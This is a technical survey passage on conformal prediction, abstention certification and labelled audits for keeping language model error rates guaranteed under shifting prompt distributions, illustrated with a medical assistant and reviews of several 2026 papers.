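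The density ratio w(x) from earlier sections also applies to this test. Covariate shift doesn't change the probability of a wrong answer to a given prompt, so the ratio among wrongly answered prompts is w(x) times a constant. As with weighted conformal prediction, an exact guarantee requires the true ratio, and errors in an estimated ratio weaken the guarantee. This test also has less calibration data, because it uses only prompts with wrong answers.

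Limiting the Type I error does not limit the share of returned answers that are wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, and the test accepts 10% of wrong answers and half of correct ones. Users see 4 wrong answers and 30 correct ones, so 12% are wrong. If harder questions raise the number of wrong answers to 70, users see 7 wrong answers and 15 correct ones, so 32% are wrong, even though the test still accepts 10% of wrong answers and half of correct ones.

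### Certifying a minimum answer rate

An abstention rule can keep its error rate low by answering almost no questions. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who promises that, on shifted traffic, the system will answer at least a share β of questions and at most a share α of those answers will be wrong. Their procedure either certifies both promises with confidence 1 − δ or issues no certificate.

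A given model can't achieve every combination of error rate and share of questions answered. At its old threshold, the medical assistant has error rates of 4% on general questions and 24% on drug questions. If it answers all the general questions, which are 30% of traffic, and a random 18% of the drug questions, it answers 43% of all questions with an error rate of 10%. It can't answer more at that error rate unless something distinguishes safer drug questions from riskier ones. More data can't raise this maximum, which Liu and colleagues call the frontier.

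The procedure needs n labelled prompts from calibration, m unlabelled prompts from deployment, and a fixed list of confidence cut-offs:

1. Split each set of prompts into two parts, one for estimating the weights and one for testing.
2. Divide the prompts into K kinds fixed in advance, and estimate one weight per kind, capped at a known limit B.
3. For each cut-off, give every accepted calibration answer a value of 1 − α if it is wrong and −α if it is right, and every withheld answer a value of 0. Compute an upper confidence limit for the weighted average. The cut-off passes if the limit is below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
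4. Compute a lower confidence limit for the share of deployment prompts that the cut-off accepts. The cut-off passes if this is at least β.
5. Among the cut-offs that pass both tests, certify the one with the highest lower limit in step 4. If none passes, refuse.

With α = 0.1, a wrong answer counts 0.9 and a right one −0.1, so it takes nine right answers to offset one wrong answer of the same weight. The procedure divides the total failure probability δ between the weights and all the tests, so it is safe to pick the best cut-off afterwards. Step 4 uses no weights because the prompts already come from deployment.

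The data required depends on the slack s, the distance between the promised answer rate and the frontier. Liu and colleagues show that, when the weights are known, it is enough for the number of labelled prompts n to be of order β/(κs)² and the number of unlabelled prompts m to be of order β/s², where κ is how far the error rate of questions near the frontier exceeds α. In the example, κ is 14 percentage points. A promised answer rate of 33% leaves a slack of 10 points and requires about 1,700 labelled prompts and 33 unlabelled ones, before constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the slack would quadruple both numbers.

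When the weights are unknown, no valid procedure can work with less data than this one over a range of settings, and knowing an upper limit B on the ratio doesn't make certification possible in general. Liu and colleagues prove that for α = β = 50% and B of 2 or more, every sample size has an achievable pair of guarantees that a valid procedure fails to certify at least half the time. The earlier method of dividing α by B still controls errors here, but it can't guarantee that half the questions will be answered. This is why the procedure assumes constant weights within each of the K kinds.

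They tested it on 1,024 synthetic settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each.

| Rule | Settings in which it certified | Settings with significantly too many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure with known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Procedure with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit without a minimum answer rate | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Plug-in estimates without confidence limits | 1,024 | 662 |
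| Worst-case rule | 0 | 0 |

Weighted conformal prediction offers neither of these guarantees, so its failures here don't contradict the guarantee it does offer. They show that a team can't turn average coverage into a guarantee about returned answers. The 8 in the second row is the more sobering result. In one setting, the procedure with known weights always certified with a total sample of 16,384, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two versions differ in other details, so weight estimation may not explain the whole factor of 64. With the larger sample, the procedure always certified for four kinds of prompt, in 72% of runs for eight kinds, and never for 16 or more.

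Across 640 synthetic cases in one family of simulations, the usual effective sample size had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the amount of data the procedure needed. A similar measure computed over accepted prompts alone had a correlation of 0.94. In a second family, the correlation for that measure was 0.50, partly because many cases hit the limit on sample size. A team that withholds answers should at least recompute the effective sample size after removing the prompts whose answers it withheld.

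The test on real language models used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, for calibration and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, for deployment. To be certified, a model had to answer at least 60% of questions with an error rate of at most 10%, at 95% confidence. The procedure refused to certify Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in all 1,000 runs for each model. Labelled NewsQA answers were later used to estimate the highest answer rate possible at 10% error, which was 5% for Llama-3-8B and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both far below 60%. At 20% error, the better model reached 52.5%. The plug-in rule certified Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, although 27.8% of the model's answers were wrong.

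The refusals were therefore right, but they are weak evidence that the procedure can distinguish feasible promises from infeasible ones. It also refused in almost all of the synthetic settings, including hundreds in which the version with known weights could certify, and it has not yet certified a real workload. Its guarantee also fails if the harder questions within one of the K kinds are more common in deployment than in calibration, as with the drug questions about three or more medicines.

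When the procedure refuses, it gives a reason that suggests what to do next. If no cut-off accepts enough deployment prompts, more unlabelled prompts may help. If some cut-offs accept enough prompts but none passes the error test, the operator may need more labelled answers. If the promises lie beyond the frontier, the operator has to use a better model or promise less. The procedure can't identify this last case by itself, so in the NewsQA test it reported only that the error test had failed.

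### Five drug prompts in a thousand

In the earlier case with 995 general and 5 drug calibration prompts, a new drug question puts 12.3% of the mass at infinity. This exceeds α = 0.1, so the filter deletes every claim. The five drug scores also keep the threshold high for general users, whose answers lose true claims because of drug questions that the assistant doesn't answer anyway.

The team has three options. It can limit the guarantee to general-health answers, which gives drug prompts a weight of zero and sets the threshold at the 897th smallest of the 995 general scores. It can check more drug answers, or it can accept a larger α.

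For any topic with deployment share q and n_k calibration prompts, the mass at infinity is q/(n_k + q). It is at most α when n_k is at least q(1 − α)/α, which is 6.3 here. Seven drug prompts, two more than the team has, are therefore enough for a finite threshold. But the effective sample size would be only about 14, and the threshold for a drug question would be at least as high as every drug score. Lou and Luo's posterior rule, which targets 95% confidence in the calibration set at hand, requires at least 14 drug prompts to return a finite threshold. With 50 drug prompts, the effective sample size is 101.

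Raising α requires no new labels. The threshold for drug questions becomes finite when α is just above 12.3%, but at 12.5% at most eight of the 995 general scores can exceed it. At 15%, the threshold is usually the highest of the five drug scores.

The table's last column shows how often a calibration set would give a threshold at which more than 15% of drug answers contain a false claim. The calculation assumes the error rates from earlier sections, where about 2.4% of general answers contain a false claim when 15% of drug answers do.

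| Response | New answers to check | Share of users served | Drug scores above the threshold | Chance that over 15% of drug answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee general health only | 0 | 30% | Not applicable | No drug answers |
| Check two more drug answers | 2 | 100% | 0 of 7 | About 31% |
| Check 45 more drug answers | 45 | 100% | About 5 or 6 of 50 | About 22% |
| Raise α to 15% | 0 | 100% | 0 of 5 | About 44% |

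If a pharmacist is available, checking 45 more answers is the best choice, because the work is small compared with the 1,000 answers the team has already checked. Until then, the team should offer the guarantee only for general health prompts. Checking only two more answers or raising α would also satisfy the formula, but the threshold would then depend on a single score. The team should also decide in advance how many more answers to check. If it keeps checking until the threshold looks good, the stopping point depends on the scores and the guarantee no longer holds.

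### A decision table

The checks below need only the weights and the deployment log. The numbers are for α = 0.1. After each refusal, the team has to recompute the weights and repeat the remaining checks, because the refusal changes the mix of accepted prompts.

| Finding | Response | Basis for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from calibration make up more than 10% of the log | Refuse those topics or label some of their prompts | Derived: the threshold is infinite |
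| Absent topics make up 10% or less | Refuse them, or let their share use up part of α | Judgement |
| A prompt's mass at infinity exceeds 10% | Refuse the prompt | Derived: the filter would delete every claim |
| Effective size below 9 | Refuse the deployment or the prompts with the largest weights | Derived, if every prompt gets the largest calibration weight |
| Effective size from 9 to 81 | Compute the mass at infinity directly | Derived, under the same condition |
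| Effective size below about 100 | Label more prompts or add a safety margin | Judgement |
| Classifier ranks over 95% of pairs correctly, or effective size is below 5% of the calibration set | Refuse the deployment or narrow it | Judgement: Lou and Luo's screen |
| Effective size from the log is far below the size from calibration weights | Treat the overlap as poor | Judgement |
| None of the above | Certify provisionally and check a sample of answers | Flat weights can pass every check |

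The cut-off of 100 for the effective sample size reflects how much variation a team will tolerate. For an error rate near 10%, the standard deviation is roughly 30 percentage points divided by the square root of the effective size, which is 3 points at 100 and 1.5 at 400. A team that has to stay within one or two points needs an effective size of several hundred.

Lou and Luo used the 95% and 5% limits to choose which splits of their satellite data to evaluate, and didn't derive either from a theorem. The ranking check is weak at detecting topic shifts. With 995 general and 5 drug prompts, a classifier that identifies topics perfectly ranks 85% of pairs correctly, well below the 95% limit, even though the calibration set can't support an answer to 70% of users. The effective size required by the 5% limit also grows with the calibration set, from 50 for 1,000 prompts to 1,000 for 20,000, which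 is more than most thresholds need.

The original 700 general and 300 drug prompts pass these checks, so the team can certify provisionally. With 980 general and 20 drug prompts, the threshold is finite, but the effective sample size of 41 is below both limits set by judgement, so the team should check more drug answers before relying on the result.

### Users who get no answer

The error rate leaves out the harm done by refusing. A patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin and gets no answer may call a pharmacist, but may also guess or ask a chatbot without a filter. *KMM-CP* suggests that medical systems could pass unfamiliar cases to clinicians. That works only if clinicians have time for these cases, which here would be 70% of the traffic.

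Whether to refuse depends on what the user would do without an answer. As a rough guide, if one false claim about a drug does as much harm as five unanswered questions, answering is better when the error rate is below 20%. The team in the original example should therefore refuse drug questions at the unweighted threshold, where 24% of the answers are wrong, and answer them at the weighted one, where 13% are. This comparison ignores true claims that the filter deletes, and the five-to-one ratio has to come from medical judgement, not from a calibration method.

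Refusals also affect some users more than others. The assistant refuses questions on topics that were rare in calibration, which here are questions from patients on blood thinners. A wrong answer could harm these patients most, and perhaps no answer could too. The pattern is harder to see with a source-target classifier, which may give large weights to prompts in another dialect or with many spelling mistakes, even if the model answers them just as well. The team can measure each user group's refusal rate without any labels and focus its next round of checking on the groups with the highest rates.

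Refusing a topic can also change what people ask. Once users learn that the assistant won't discuss drug interactions, some will leave out the second medicine or phrase the question as one about general health. The topic classifier then accepts these questions, so the general health questions become harder than those in the calibration set.

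## Changing prompts and labelled audits

The methods described so far assume a fixed mix of deployment prompts, but the mix usually keeps changing. A new clinic or a flu season can change what the medical assistant's users ask within days, making the existing weights out of date. The team can keep re-estimating the weights from new prompts, or it can adjust the threshold whenever someone checks an answer. Checked answers also let the team respond if the model starts to do worse on the same questions, which reweighting can't correct.

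### Re-estimating the ratio as prompts arrive

The simplest approach is to recompute the weights from the most recent prompts, but the team has to choose how many. Suppose the share of drug questions rises by one percentage point every 100 prompts. An estimate from the last 2,000 prompts will be about ten points too low on average. An estimate from the last 100 will be about half a point too low on average, but its standard error will be nearly five points.

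Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, avoid this choice by running several estimators at once. Their method filters claims and needs no labels after the initial calibration. It models the density ratio as the exponential of a weighted sum of features, as logistic regression does, and repeats these steps for each new prompt:

1. Restart any estimator whose lifetime has ended. The lifetimes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to roughly the length of the stream.
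2. Average the estimators' coefficients, giving more weight to those that have recently performed well.
3. Compute the weighted threshold from the original calibration scores, with the new prompt's own weight at infinity, and filter the answer.
4. Update every estimator with the new prompt and its unchecked answer.

A restarted estimator begins from the current average but discards its record of past updates, so its next steps are larger. Estimators with short lifetimes therefore react quickly to sudden changes, and those with long lifetimes average out noise.

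### What the CoFact bound requires

The theorem limits the gap between α and the average error rate over T prompts. Let V be the total movement of the deployment distribution, found by adding up the absolute changes in probability from each prompt to the next. With n calibration prompts, the stated bound on the gap is of order

max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap shrinks to zero if the team has many calibration prompts and the mix moves slowly relative to the length of the stream.

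However, the proof in the appendix supports only (V/T)^(1/3), which is larger. It shows that the estimators' average excess loss is of order (V/T)^(2/3). The error in the weights, which affects the error rate, is at most of the order of the square root of that loss, so the exponent halves to 1/3.

If the medical assistant's traffic moves once from 30% to 70% drug questions, V is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Over 2,000 prompts, the first part of the bound is then about 2 percentage points with the stated exponent and 7 with the proved one. If the mix switches back and forth every 45 prompts, the two figures are 7 and 26 points. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they show how the bound grows as the mix changes more but can't be used to predict the error rate.

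The theorem also assumes covariate shift, an upper limit on the true ratio, and estimated weights that do not shrink towards zero on the calibration data. Its strongest assumption is that the true ratio has the exponential form at every step. If the ratio doesn't have this form, CoFact can produce the flat weights described earlier, and more prompts won't correct them.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over the whole period. For example, an error rate of 5% in the first half and 15% in the second averages 10%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail over shorter intervals.

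### CoFact's results

The main experiments use MedLFQA, the medical benchmark from earlier sections, and WikiData, a set of short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Hu and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration and drew streams of 2,000 test cases from the other half. Their sampling favoured long responses on MedLFQA and people with little-read Wikipedia pages on WikiData. Over time, the mix of cases changed steadily, followed a sine wave, alternated between two states or switched at random.

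The target coverage was 90%. The table shows the range of average results across the four patterns for three methods: CoFact, Mohri and Hashimoto's standard filter, and Cherian and colleagues' group-wise filter.

| Method | MedLFQA coverage | MedLFQA claims kept | WikiData coverage | WikiData claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 80.8% to 82.8% | 91% | 87.5% to 88.4% | 78% |
| Group-wise filter | 93.7% to 94.9% | 36% to 40% | 71.6% to 72.6% | 91% |
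| CoFact | 89.4% to 90.0% | 71% to 72% | 89.5% to 89.7% | 75% |

CoFact came closest to the target in every case. The gain was large on MedLFQA but only one to two points on WikiData, where the standard filter was already close to the target. The test streams also suited CoFact, because the resampling probabilities had the same exponential form as its estimator.

It is less clear that CoFact did well because it tracks changes. The paper compares it with one-off weights from a classifier that had seen all the test cases in advance, which is impossible in a live system. On MedLFQA, these weights gave about 85% coverage. Even when the shift was constant and there was nothing to track, they gave only 85.9%, while CoFact gave 90.4%. Most of CoFact's lead on MedLFQA must therefore have another cause, such as a better-fitting estimator or more mass at infinity. On WikiData, the one-off weights gave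 88.7% to 89.5% coverage and kept slightly more claims than CoFact.

A small calibration set mainly reduced the share of claims that CoFact kept. With about 240 MedLFQA prompts for calibration, it had 91% to 92% coverage and kept 61% to 62% of claims.

WildChat+ is a more realistic test because its prompts come from real users in the order they sent them. Hu and colleagues built it from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, by selecting 1,450 prompts that could be answered using Wikipedia. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact's coverage was below the 90% target for the first 50 steps, when it had seen few new prompts, and was close to the target after step 150. The standard filter's coverage stayed below the target. The group-wise filter kept more claims but had much lower coverage.

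The paper reports these results only as curves, without exact figures. Each point averages about 100 answers, so the standard error in a single run is roughly three percentage points. WildChat+ is a single stream, and repeated runs on the same split by date don't show how CoFact would perform on another stream. For the medical assistant, the slow start matters most because users would be least protected just after a change.

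### Adjusting the level after each checked answer

If someone checks every answer, the team can correct the error rate directly. PromptShift-CRC, by Opoku and Banahene, combines this correction with similarity weights. It gives a past prompt at distance d from the new one in the embedding space a weight proportional to exp(−d²/h²), where h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the new prompt is unlike the past ones, the method relies more on the most recent prompts, whatever their content.

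The method sets the threshold for a working error level α_t instead of the target α. After each answer, it updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the answer counted as an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, an error lowers the level by 0.018, which tends to raise the threshold. An answer without an error raises the level by 0.002, so nine such answers offset one error.

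This update controls the long-run error rate whatever the weights are. Adding up T updates gives

error rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no error can occur and the level rises. Above 1, the threshold is minus infinity, so an error is certain and the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since the level starts at α, the error rate differs from α by at most

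(max{α, 1 − α} + γ) / (Tγ).

With γ = 0.02 and 2,000 answers, the bound is 2.3 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the weights and would still hold if a team shuffled them at random among the past prompts, so the team can't tell from an error rate near 10% whether the weights help.

An answer with no false claims can't cause an error even if a claim filter keeps everything, so the level can climb well above 1 and the error rate can stay below the target. The upper limit on errors still holds because it depends only on how low the level can go. Over 2,000 answers, the error rate can exceed 10% by at most (0.1 + 0.02)/(2,000 × 0.02), or 0.3 percentage points.

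The same sum casts doubt on one comparison in CoFact. Hu and colleagues also tested this kind of update with several step sizes, giving it true labels after every answer. With a small, well-chosen step, it did about as well as CoFact. With γ = 0.01, they report that it reached about 98.5% to 98.8% coverage on MedLFQA but kept only 11% to 16% of claims. However, at 98.5% coverage, the update would have raised the level from 0.1 to 1.8 over 2,000 answers. Because the level rises by at most 0.001 per answer, it would have been above 1 for at least the last 800, and the filter would have kept every claim in those answers. These runs can't have followed the published update, so they are poor evidence against large steps.

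### Whether similarity weights help

The long-run error rate doesn't distinguish the methods, so Opoku and Banahene measured the error rate just after the mix changed, using synthetic streams and recorded outputs from small language models. For RealToxicityPrompts, which contains prompts that can lead to toxic text, GPT-2 wrote the continuations and a classifier scored their toxicity. For MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the questions, and the score was the standard one for multiple choice. The table gives the error rate over the 150 steps after each change, with a target of 10%.

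| Rule | Synthetic | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the level update | 21.4% | 11.2% | 9.3% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Short recent window with the level update | 8.8% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Longer recent window with the level update | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| DtACI | 7.9% | 9.7% | 9.0% |

The recent-window rules give equal weight to the latest prompts and ignore their content. DtACI also uses a recent window but combines several step sizes. On the synthetic streams, the level update made far more difference than the similarity weights, which gave no consistent advantage over a simple window.

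A rule can also lower its error rate just by setting higher thresholds, so Opoku and Banahene compared PromptShift-CRC with recent-window rules at the same average threshold. The difference in error rate was at most 0.55 percentage points on any synthetic stream and at most 0.2 points in any of the eight settings with real outputs. DtACI did as well or better in most settings.

On MMLU, there was little for the weights to correct because the 90th percentile of the scores was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four subject categories, although the median ranged from 0.097 to 0.551. On the toxicity data, the 90th percentile ranged from 0.004 to 0.583, but the weights were nearly equal, with an effective sample size of 727 out of 768. Dividing h by four reduced the effective sample size to 67 for a rule that used only similarity weights, but still gave no consistent gain. Making the same kinds of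 prompt return later in the stream, when similar past prompts should have been most useful, did not help either.

PromptShift-CRC's one advantage is that the team doesn't need to choose a window. The best window was the shortest on the synthetic streams and the longest on the toxicity data, and PromptShift-CRC always beat the worst window.

These results may not carry over to current systems. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and scored only 60.5% on the MMLU questions and 23.7% on TruthfulQA, another multiple-choice benchmark. None of the experiments filtered claims in free text. The weights would have more to correct if a model's reliability varied more between topics.

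### With and without feedback

The results for CoFact and PromptShift-CRC are compatible because the two methods use different information. CoFact has only one old set of checked answers, so it can adapt only by reweighting them. PromptShift-CRC receives the score of every answer after the decision, so its calibration set already includes recent prompts, and its level update corrects whatever error remains.

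Opoku and Banahene included a simplified density-ratio rule loosely based on CoFact, and its results were close to those of PromptShift-CRC. But that rule also used the level update and fresh scores, so its results suggest only that ratio weights add little when labels keep arriving. They don't show how much the weights add without labels. No experiment here compares the full CoFact method with PromptShift-CRC on the same stream with the same feedback.

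Few teams can check every answer from a medical assistant, but a team could check a random sample and update the level only after those checks. T then counts only the checked answers, so the bound is much weaker. With 100 checks and γ = 0.02, the error rate among the checked answers could be as high as 16%. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the threshold jump more after each error.

The checker should also look at the claims that the filter deleted. If the checker sees only the filtered answer and finds no error, the team learns that the score is at or below the threshold, but not how far below. Labels from the filtered answer alone are enough to update the level, but not to calculate a lower threshold.

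### When the same questions get worse answers

Prompts alone can't reveal a conditional shift. If the provider replaces the model while users keep asking the same questions, the topic shares, the source-target classifier and the effective sample size all stay the same.

The team can sometimes detect a change from the model's outputs without labels, such as when a new version writes longer answers or assigns higher confidence. But without labels, it can't tell whether the new version is right more often or just more confident. Some changes don't affect the outputs at all, such as a new safety warning that makes a formerly true claim false.

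The audit by Doula and Mühlhäuser, described in the first section, shows how unpredictable the loss of coverage can be. They tested twelve combinations of temperature and numerical precision on four benchmarks, and coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro. Mean coverage fell from 91.2% to 82.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 90.1% to 86.3% on DBpedia-14, which asks for the category of a text. It changed by only a few percentage points on Mobile Actions, a set of commands for phones.

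Coverage differed widely between models, which the overall averages do not show. When Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployment precision and averaged over temperatures, mean coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 56.7% for one model to 92.2% for another. The paper concludes that temperature and precision can each reduce coverage on their own. That is hard to confirm from these summaries, because they fix or average only the deployment settings, while the calibration temperature and precision still vary.

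If the team knows which settings might be used, it can calibrate separately for each and apply the highest threshold. This guarantees coverage under every listed setting. In the experiments, it restored target coverage in nearly all cases but made the answer sets larger. Pooling calibration data from all twelve settings worked less well, giving only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the settings from the outputs. For each question, they counted how many options each setting's threshold would return, and used the list of counts to narrow down the possible settings. The method needs no labels at deployment, but it needs labelled calibration data from every setting, so it can't recognise a change that nobody anticipated.

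The experiments used small models and tasks with a fixed list of answers, for which recalibration takes little work. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question stays the same when the model changes, so the team only has to run the new model on the old questions. But a new model's free-text answers contain new claims that someone has to check.

Chen and colleagues studied this harder case. They found that factuality fell when calibration and deployment answers came from different models, and that the guarantee was not robust to distractors, a form of adversarial input. They concluded that calibration data must closely match deployment conditions. Their results also suggest a way to reduce the computation needed for rescoring. Small models that test whether a reference text supports a claim matched or outperformed language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth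 of the computation. A team that changes only the confidence scorer can rescore the old claims and keep their labels.

CoFact's definition of the input appears to avoid the need for new labels when the model changes. Hu and colleagues include the answer and its claims in the input along with the prompt. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so under this definition a new model causes a covariate shift, provided the confidence scorer stays the same. The weights can correct this shift only if the old model also wrote answers like the new ones. If the new model makes a kind of mistake that the old one never made, the calibration answers contain no examples of it to reweight. The experiments on MedLFQA and WikiData used answers from a single model, so they don't test this idea.

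### How many answers to audit

A labelled audit measures the error rate directly. The team draws a random sample of recent deployment answers, checks them by hand and counts the errors. This works under any kind of shift and doesn't require weights or a model of what changed.

The size of the audit depends on how large a rise the team wants to detect. Let p_0 be the acceptable error rate and p_1 the higher rate that the audit should catch. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual approximation is

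n = (1.645 × √(p_0(1 − p_0)) + 0.842 × √(p_1(1 − p_1)))² / (p_1 − p_0)².

For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives

(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 252,

so the team needs about 250 answers. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact power with 250 answers is slightly lower, at about 76%. With 270 answers and an alarm at 36 or more errors, it is about 80%.

| Error rate to detect, from 10% | Answers to check |
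|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,470 |
| 15% | about 250 |
| 18% | about 105 |
| 20% | about 70 |

The 18% row is the medical assistant's error rate when the team ignored the change in topics, so a modest audit would probably have caught that failure. Small rises take many more labelled answers to detect. With 270 answers, a rise to 12% would go unnoticed about 72% of the time, so an audit that raises no alarm doesn't prove that the error rate is 10% or less.

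Auditing each topic separately can reduce the number of answers the team has to label. In the earlier example with harder drug questions, the error rate on those questions rose from 13% to 20.5%, which raised the overall rate from about 10% to 15%. Detecting the change takes about 140 answers if they all come from drug questions, but about 225 if they come from all traffic. The team should still check some answers on every topic, since it can't know in advance where the model will get worse.

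Repeated audits raise the chance of a false alarm. If the error rate stays at 10%, twelve monthly audits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. The team can keep the yearly chance at 5% by dividing each audit's false-alarm rate by twelve, but each audit then needs about 480 answers to keep its 80% power.

The sample has to be random. If the pharmacist checks only answers that users complain about, the error rate will probably look too high, and false claims that sound plausible will be missing from the sample. The pharmacist also shouldn't see the model's confidence, because it could influence the verdict.

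### What should trigger recalibration

Some changes justify recalibration before any audit. If the provider announces a new model version, waiting for 36 errors to recalibrate exposes users to a risk the team already knows about. What the team should do depends on which old labels are still valid.

| Trigger | Response | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares in the log change | Recompute the weights and the threshold | None, if the topics have enough calibration prompts |
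| A new topic appears | Refuse it until the team has checked enough answers | Answers on that topic |
| The confidence scorer changes | Rescore the old claims and reset the threshold | None |
| The model, its settings, the system prompt or the retrieved documents change | Generate new answers to the calibration prompts | All new claims |
| Medical guidance changes | Recheck the affected claims | Only those claims |
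| Answer length or confidence shifts without a known cause | Audit immediately | A random sample |
| An audit raises an alarm | Raise the threshold or stop answering, and look for the cause | A new calibration set, unless the cause allows a cheaper fix |

The team can base the trigger for recomputing topic weights on the error rate instead of the size of the shift. At the weighted threshold, the assistant's error rate is 11 percentage points higher on drug questions than on general ones. If the team tolerates a one-point rise in the overall error rate, it should recompute the weights when the share of drug questions has risen by about nine points.

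Unfamiliar prompts are a reason to audit, but they don't by themselves show that the threshold has failed. Opoku and Banahene tested whether the average distance between a new prompt and the weighted past prompts could predict errors. On MMLU, the distance was larger for a random error than for a random non-error 51% of the time, barely better than chance. On the toxicity data the figure was 43% to 44%, so errors were slightly more common on familiar prompts.

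After an alarm, the audited answers can help set a temporary threshold if the checker examined every claim, including the deleted ones. They come from the current model and prompt mix, so they need no weights. But the team is using them because they contained many errors, and a sample chosen for its results no longer gives the exact guarantee, so the team should draw fresh answers for the permanent threshold.
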